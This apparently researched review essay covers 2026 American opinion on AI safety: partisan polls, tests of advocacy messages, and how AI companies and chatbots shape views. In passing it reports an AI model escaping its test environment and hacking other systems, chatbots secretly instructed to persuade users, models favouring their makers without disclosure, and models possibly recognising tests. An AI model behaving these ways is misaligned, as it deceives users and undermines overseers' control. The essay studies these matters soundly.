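A large gap between the parties may be an old one, so it is evidence of polarisation only if it has grown. The largest gap in Annenberg's surveys, on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, did not grow during 2026. Some of that gap may have little to do with AI, since Republicans who say the government has done too little are criticising a Republican administration. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

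| Question put to Americans | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, Feb–March 2026 | 57% | 39% | 18 |
| | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, Feb–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the country | Annenberg, Feb–March 2026 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
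| | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gap shrank by two or three points on all three repeated questions, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Annenberg's last interviews took place two months before Trump's posts, so the table cannot show any effect of the posts.

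Worry about extinction from AI has clearly polarised, at least by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Opinion on global warming also began to divide mostly because Democrats moved.

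Trump's posts cannot have caused most of that gap, because it had three years to develop. In March, YouGov asked a more general question and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that a technology would cause the end of the human race. So Democrats were already more likely to worry about this kind of threat six months before the president called it a hoax.

It is too early to call AI safety as a whole a partisan issue. Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast and want it kept under human control. The parties differ more on how frightened they are of AI, how much to worry about China and, most of all, how well Trump is handling AI. They hardly differ on some of the questions with the most undecided respondents. In Annenberg's spring wave, 15% of each party wanted the states to take the lead on regulation, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans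 wanted the federal government to do it. There is no newer poll to show whether undecided Republicans have taken a side on that question since September.

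## How safety advocates try to persuade and what the tests show

Safety advocates can usually count the people who sign a letter or come to a rally, but those counts are little evidence of persuasion, because most signers and marchers probably agreed before the campaign reached them. Experiments are better evidence, but few exist, and nearly all measure opinion minutes after people hear the message.

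### Letters, books, advertisements and rallies

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to MediaPost's *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter drew about 25 times as many signatures, but the employees were asking for limits on their own companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, relies instead on the range of its endorsers, which include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America.

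Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. About 180 people heard Soares present its argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Other advocates are looking for better communicators. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Bay Area gathering on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One speaker, Jeffrey Ladish, had left a job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people who could explain it.

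In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the company Don't Panic, planning to show a film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's reach is not yet known. Some people who share MIRI's concerns doubt it will work. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so it convinces viewers only that human extinction would be bad. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea.

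Protests have grown but remain small. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, its biggest protest until then. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November. Hundreds marched through London on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reports that about two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally there on 17 September, at the height of the dispute over the extinction warnings. A protest can reach far more people through the news than in the street, and it may attract or repel them.

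### The case against starting with extinction

Many of these campaigns lead with the claim that AI could kill everyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take this danger seriously, but argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that advocates should instead start with harms people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job or a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to themselves. They acknowledge that nobody had tested these explanations directly on AI.

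They also point to internet searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a 16-year-old's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The comparison is a little unfair to the extinction message because it sets an argument against an event. Public interest in nuclear safety also rose after accidents.

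Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last.

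A ranking can't show whether the low-ranked messages work. If a message about jobs raised the share of people willing to sign a petition by 12 points and one about extinction raised it by 8, extinction would rank below jobs even though both worked. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, so they could not tell whether a low-ranked message had a small effect or none. They also tested three messages per theme, which is very few, so one message could shift a theme's average. An odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been around zero, the middle of the scale.

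In their own focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the advice about jobs, because a message can rank first and still lead someone to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

People who rejected the extinction warning in 2023 gave reasons that only partly fit the psychological account. In April that year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 4% of American adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In a later survey, 36% of Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement said that other problems mattered more, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Only 3% called the idea science fiction. Younger people were more likely to name other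 priorities, often climate change.

People don't always know their own reasons, and someone avoiding the thought of death is unlikely to say so. But much of this disagreement was about the statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which could have been left out. Others were waiting for evidence of danger, and the incidents AI companies have disclosed since then may have given them some.

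### How the advice held up in 2026

A larger British trial supported Trippenbach and colleagues. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms. People can easily overstate their willingness to act, but that should affect the scores for every message.

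Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposes such warnings, probably drew on the same trial in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*. He wrote that messages about extinction had largely failed, that those about warfare and the environment did better, and that those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He used these results to warn readers that a flood of alarming messages was coming. Once advocates publish their message tests, opponents can use the results to present the messages as manipulation.

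The largest shift in American opinion on AI in 2026 was against local data centres, and it also concerned a nearer harm. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include data centres among the six themes they tested, so their ranking omits this issue.

In the second step of their plan, anger about nearer harms produces laws that also reduce catastrophic ones. A legislature responding to a teenager's suicide might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept legal liability. Those rules would also apply to models that could help someone build a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They warn that campaigns may win only small fixes such as age limits on chatbots. A moratorium on data centres, like New York's, is a bigger measure, but it restricts construction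 and requires no safety tests. The evidence so far supports the first step of the plan much better than the second.

Extinction warnings nevertheless had effects that no message test measured. By September the president was responding to them, company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and American liberals were more worried about extinction than they had been in 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves note that elites and institutions decide policy when the public isn't paying much attention. If so, a message that persuades a thousand AI researchers could matter more than one that ranks first in a national test. The two sides may be arguing about different audiences.

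Some advocates may not have to choose between warning about current harms and warning about future catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. The incident may help because it gives people something real to picture between a lost job and the end of the world. But focus groups are small and have no control group, so they are better for finding a promising story than for proving that it works.

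### What risk arguments do to the people who read them

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, published in 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

In the first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. The researchers removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

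Strong competing frames often cancel each other out, but here the counterarguments seem to have done more than that. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, and the first poll had only 40 participants. The researchers also included a fake argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it about as compelling as the real ones, which suggests that "compelling" ratings mean very little. Its effect on estimates was the third worst of the eleven arguments.

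Longer warnings have had clearer effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans to read extracts from published articles and questioned them before and after. Most of the 815 people in the analysis read neutral explanations of AI, and describing AI in human terms made little difference to their views. Another 97 read a packet about catastrophic risks, and their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI.

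The 97 also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. That is awkward for advocates whose main proposal is mandatory testing, because frightened readers may conclude that tests are pointless. But part of the drop may come from the survey itself, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading and did not vary which set came first. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked that question in the same words both times.

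Soares's Harvard talk shifted opinions more than the short arguments did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of the audience taken before and after the hour-long event. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, put counterarguments to Soares on stage. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

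| Earlier knowledge of the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide. Newcomers changed their estimates most, as Zaller's model would predict when everyone hears the message.

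The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement when they arrived, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Half of those who wrote the study had an interest in the talk going well. The study had no comparison group or follow-up survey, and the effect may have faded within weeks, as most persuasion does.

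A message's emotional tone can also matter, and it may affect fear and support for policy differently. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about existential risk raised people's perception of the danger most. A hopeful appeal increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Both appeals did better than the control group, a comparison that a forced ranking leaves out. This suggests that extinction messages can increase support for rules even if they inspire little action.

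### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics say advocates draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They published their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were all about extinction, another's were about present harms and a third's were about benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed.

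Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares these readers' ratings of present harms with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
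| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, came close to significance but did not reappear in the repeat study, which had more participants. Participants rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they saw.

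People can apparently worry about both extinction from AI and its present harms. Politicians, newspapers and funders may find that harder, because they have limited time, space and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments suggest talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Experiments on individual readers can't settle it. Researchers would have to check whether legislators and foundations did less about present harms when extinction was in the news.

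### Who delivers the message

Advocates have recruited a wide range of messengers but have tested few of them. *Messages, frames and messengers* argues that the AI safety field lacks an equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that studies audiences, gives free advice on messages and trains trusted people to deliver them.

Appeals to expert opinion have done poorly in the available tests. In AI Impacts' polls, the argument that experts take the risk seriously was the worst at raising people's estimates of it. A reader of the post suggested this may be because the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates. Half of the participants had started at 11% or more, so some may have moved down towards the experts. If that is right, advocates who quote a 5% chance of extinction to alarm people may reassure those who had guessed higher. Only about 45 people saw each argument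 in the main poll, so the ranking could easily be different in a larger one. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that a direct statement of the risk to jobs or children did better than an appeal to consensus.

None of these experiments gave people the same argument from different messengers. There is no comparable evidence on former employees, clergy, parents or politicians, so advocates have to rely on research about other subjects. Studies of vaccines and climate change suggest that a pastor or a Republican governor would reach some conservatives whom a Berkeley researcher would not, and that a politician would put off some supporters of the other party. Former employees know the companies from inside, but people who distrust the industry could see them either as whistleblowers or as part of the industry.

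Testing messengers against each other would not be difficult. If half of people support a policy, detecting a five-point difference between two messengers takes roughly 1,600 people per messenger. Comparing a scientist, a former employee, a pastor, a parent and a politician would take about 8,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

### When a poll becomes a message

Advocates also commission polls, which can influence people who never took part. A group pays for a survey and publishes the most striking majority it finds, journalists repeat it, and legislators learn that a safety law would be popular. Voters learn what other voters think, which may make a position seem more normal.

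An accurate poll result can work against the group that publishes it. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to guess how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% held that view. Publishing the 9% figure would have shown most people that fewer Americans were worried than they had thought.

Small differences in wording can change poll results. In 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with a question that mentioned "some" technology leaders in favour, rather than the more than 1,000 in one YouGov version, and added that other leaders disagreed. Polls differed much more on whether AI would do more good than harm. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9% expected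 more good, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll, which also offered more answer options.

The AI Policy Institute published the full wording of its June 2026 poll questions and paired most policy options with the strongest objection to them. Both are good practice, and the pairing makes a large majority harder to get than asking about the policy alone would. The results still depend heavily on which alternative respondents are offered, as the questions about bans showed, so a reader should check what the alternative was before quoting a majority.

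The institute describes differences between the parties as negligible, but its poll is too small to measure them precisely. Its margin of error is 4.2 points, which corresponds to about 540 independent interviews. If a third of those were with Republicans and a third with Democrats, each party's figure could be off by about 7 points and the gap between them by about 10. A consistently small gap across many questions is better evidence than a small gap on one, but the poll could easily miss the beginnings of a partisan split.

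A single poll cannot show that a campaign worked. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and found a lack of good surveys that track opinion over time. They also warned that what people think about AI doesn't translate directly into what they do. Trippenbach's colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025 and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator who sees 78% support for safety standards would also need to know how many of those voters would choose a candidate because of that issue.

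## How AI companies shape opinion about AI

AI companies reach far more people than safety advocates do, because most Americans use their products. In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 79% of adults had used AI in the past month. The companies also advertise, their executives propose laws, and their chatbots answer questions about AI. Researchers have measured fairly well how far a conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's opinion, but they know much less about whether using a chatbot, seeing an advertisement or hearing an executive's warning changes what people think of AI.

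### Whether using AI makes people like it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center divides adults into non-users, light users (up to "a few times" in the past month) and heavy users ("many times" or almost every day).

| Answers of American adults, 2026 | Wave | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country | Summer | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the country | Summer | 54% | 40% | 29% |
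| AI will be good for medical research | Spring | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| AI will be good for education | Summer | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | Summer | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for personal privacy | Summer | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Summer | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users expect much more good from AI in medicine and education than other people do, but they are just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. They are slightly less likely to want more regulation, though the 8-point gap with non-users is within the margin of error. So even if using AI did make people like it, AI companies should not expect wider use to turn many people against regulation.

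The table doesn't show that using AI makes people more positive about it, because people who already liked AI are more likely to use it. Other differences between users and non-users could also affect the gap in opinion, in either direction. A third of adults aged 65 and over had not used AI that month, compared with 15% of those under 30, but the older group was much less negative about it. Age alone would therefore make non-users look more positive than users, so it cannot explain the gap and probably hides part of it.

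People also move between the groups. Heavy users fell from 38% of adults in the spring to 34% in the summer, while the share of them who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 34% to 29%. If nobody became a heavy user in those months and three-quarters of those who cut back were pessimists, the share of pessimists among the remaining heavy users would have fallen to about 29% even if nobody had changed their mind. Annenberg interviewed most of the same people in both waves, so it could check whether those who took up AI in between became more positive, but its published tables do not include that comparison.

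National trends offer little support for the idea that using AI makes people view it more favourably. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. Use may still have softened some individuals' views while news about jobs and data centres made people in general more negative.

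The best test of whether using a chatbot changes people's opinion of AI would give some people a chatbot and others nothing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a partial version of this test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and paid American voters to use it for tasks such as planning trips. Over four weeks, average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and people who disliked the service may have dropped out before the researchers chose their final sample. A small rise in trust in one chatbot also doesn't show that people trust the AI industry more.

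### Advertising and public relations

The AI industry advertises both its technology and the policies it favors. Digiday's *Facing 'AI slop' and a trust problem* describes AI platforms buying brand advertising on the scale of the Super Bowl. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned to retro-style advertisements in June, before a possible public share offering. Wilkins (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* that several companies were running new campaigns to win back the public by late July, but doubts that they will work.

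Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of the pro-industry political fundraising group Leading the Future, advertises for the laws the industry prefers. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would spend millions of dollars promoting federal rather than state regulation. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes a second campaign, which *Wired* uncovered, in which social media influencers linked to Build American AI promoted American AI and warned that Chinese AI endangered jobs, privacy and national security.

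In Annenberg's spring survey, people were most often undecided on the subjects of these two messages, whether Washington or the states should lead on regulation and how AI would affect competition with China. That makes the messages well suited to reaching people without an opinion. But Annenberg asked both questions only in the spring, so its surveys cannot show whether the advertisements changed any answers.

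A large advertising budget doesn't show that the advertising persuades people. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm from AI barely moved between March and September, a period that included OpenAI's retro advertisements and the campaigns Wilkins describes. The advertising may have had no effect, or it may have offset bad news. The companies could find out by running advertisements in randomly chosen cities and polling both there and elsewhere, as Rick Perry's campaign did in Texas.

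A company's conduct can also work as public relations. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described the dispute to people in May and asked for their reactions in their own words. Many praised Anthropic, whichever party they supported, and some treated the blacklisting as a point in its favour. But the question told them what Anthropic had refused to do, and few people would defend mass surveillance. The answers also don't show how many people had already heard of the dispute.

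### How well Americans know the companies

Many Americans know the chatbots better than the companies behind them. In June 2026 Verasight gave adults a list of AI tools, with the maker's name beside some of them, and asked which they had heard of. 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Google Gemini, 67% of Meta AI, and 51% each of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. These figures are probably a little high, because people tick names that only sound familiar. Verasight could have measured by how much if it had included a made-up tool, as other surveys did for opinions by asking about the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

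The half of the public that has not heard of Claude will presumably judge a warning from Anthropic's chief executive by its opinion of AI companies in general, which is mostly unfavourable. In a poll of 2,064 American adults in May, CBS News (2026) asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so many people must have credited them with both kinds of motive.

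The public likes AI products more than the companies that make them. YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans* gives ChatGPT a general likability score of 22.4 and Claude 15.2 among people who know them, against an average of 10.4 for AI brands. A person can enjoy using ChatGPT and still think OpenAI wants to take over their job.

Party affiliation has begun to affect how people see AI companies. Axios (2026) reported from its annual reputation survey with Harris that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Companies with smaller party gaps generally had better reputations, and Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 most visible brands. Republicans support AI rules less than Democrats do but trust most AI companies more, so an OpenAI executive who asks for regulation might persuade some Republicans whom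 a safety advocate could not, though the Harris survey didn't test this.

### Executives who warn about AI and propose rules

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require AI companies to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the end of the month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

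Executives who ask for limits on their own business are unexpected messengers only if the audience believes the limits would hurt the company. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in June only 9% of American adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 43% thought the rules mainly benefited the companies, and 33% did not know enough to say.

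The same people strongly supported rules much like those Amodei later proposed. Independent review of the most powerful systems before release had 89% support, as did requiring companies to publish their safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Verasight seems not to have offered a "not sure" answer or given any argument against the rules, so true support is probably lower. But it is high enough that executives have little need to persuade the public to back such rules. Executives' support could even lose a proposal some votes if people judged it by its sponsor, as seems to have happened when Merck lobbied for HPV vaccine mandates.

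Verasight's poll came before the September warnings and the November proposals, which were more demanding than much of what companies had asked for earlier. Some people may since have decided that the executives are sincere. Researchers could cheaply test whether the sponsor matters by describing one proposal to everyone, attributing it at random to Anthropic, to a safety group or to nobody, and comparing the support. The 33% who could not judge the companies' motives would be the most interesting group, because the sponsor's name might be their only basis for judgment.

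Executives reach politicians and journalists as well as voters. Trump answered the September warnings within weeks, and journalists give a chief executive's essay coverage they seldom give an advocate's. If the warnings change opinion, they may do so mostly through politicians' reactions.

### What a chatbot can do in one conversation

Chatbots are very good at persuading people who talk with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

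| Human persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over this group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help. However, the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was limited to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims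 were false.

AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among the better informed. This suggests that a chatbot could easily persuade people who are undecided about AI regulation, although none of the experiments was designed to test views on AI. AI also affected behaviour in the last experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

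These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

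### What a chatbot can do in ordinary use

Few people ask a chatbot to argue with them about policy, so the most obvious way for a company to change their views is to have its chatbot argue without being asked. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues tested this. After the month of ordinary use, some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

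The researchers measured support on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved it by 0.05 points, and one open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The 1-in-100 estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because it touches on jobs and money, and because few politicians have taken a position on it, which makes opinions easier to change. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered one.

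The covert chatbot had a smaller effect only partly because it rarely argued its case. Even among people with whom it did argue, the researchers estimated that its effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing remarks are a weak form of persuasion, and the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words of a conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

People given the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them. Their willingness to keep using it fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, nearly three times as much as their views on basic income had shifted. They used it about as much as everyone else during the study, but the researchers were paying them to. A company that tried this might lose more customers than it gained supporters.

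Openly trying to persuade people can also make them think less of the organisation doing it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people thought less of the organisation if it aimed to persuade rather than inform them, and also if it used an AI chatbot instead of a human. However, they were reacting to descriptions, while the people in Hackenburg's experiments changed their minds in conversations they had agreed to have. A warning may also make such conversations less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views, and concluded that the warning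 gave them some protection.

The experiments by Hackenburg and by Velez are easy to reconcile. If 5% of a company's users had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, average opinion among its users would move by about 1 point. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Very few of those would be attempts to persuade the user, and the effect of any single one would fade. But a company's chatbot can keep influencing users for years, and a company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be, which the covert experiment did not test.

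### How chatbots answer questions about AI and their makers

A chatbot whose ordinary answers favour its maker could tilt opinion even if nobody told it to. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used AI models to score how favourable each answer was. They compared the answers from a company's models with other models' answers about the same stories, and with the answers the company's models gave about its rivals. Without both comparisons, models would seem to favour their maker if its scandals were minor or if they described every company favourably.

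On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means equal treatment and 1 the greatest possible favouritism. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant bias. At each of the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest model was the least biased. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias, and the newer models may have scored lower because they were better at recognising a test.

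In one prompt, Finke and Casper asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given a report that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model answered that the allegation alone was not a valid reason. They picked this as an extreme example of a loyal answer, so it does not show what a typical answer looks like.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used less direct questions in *Value Leakage*. They asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and rarely disclosed that the company had affected its estimate. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. The OpenAI result seems to contradict Finke and Casper's, but discussing a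 scandal is a different task from making a forecast. Betley and colleagues developed their questions mainly by trying them on Claude models, so the tests may detect Claude's biases better than those of other models.

Models may also favour AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that when models mentioned AI in advice on investments, careers or studies, they usually put it first. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%.

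These studies measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured beliefs about a subject close to AI regulation. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six unmodified models from different companies. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how chatbots should behave, such as how human they should seem and which sources they should use. About 44% of people who discussed these said the conversation had changed their views.

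On the whole, views moved in the same direction as they had in earlier meetings where randomly chosen citizens read balanced material and questioned experts. People who had only talked to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so the discussion mattered, not just contact with a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, with no reliable difference between companies. This counts against the fear that chatbots are already pulling the public in their makers' direction. But the study did not cover catastrophic risks, government powers or legal liability, where a company has more to lose. The match with the citizens' meetings was also only partial, because the meetings had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chatbots did not.

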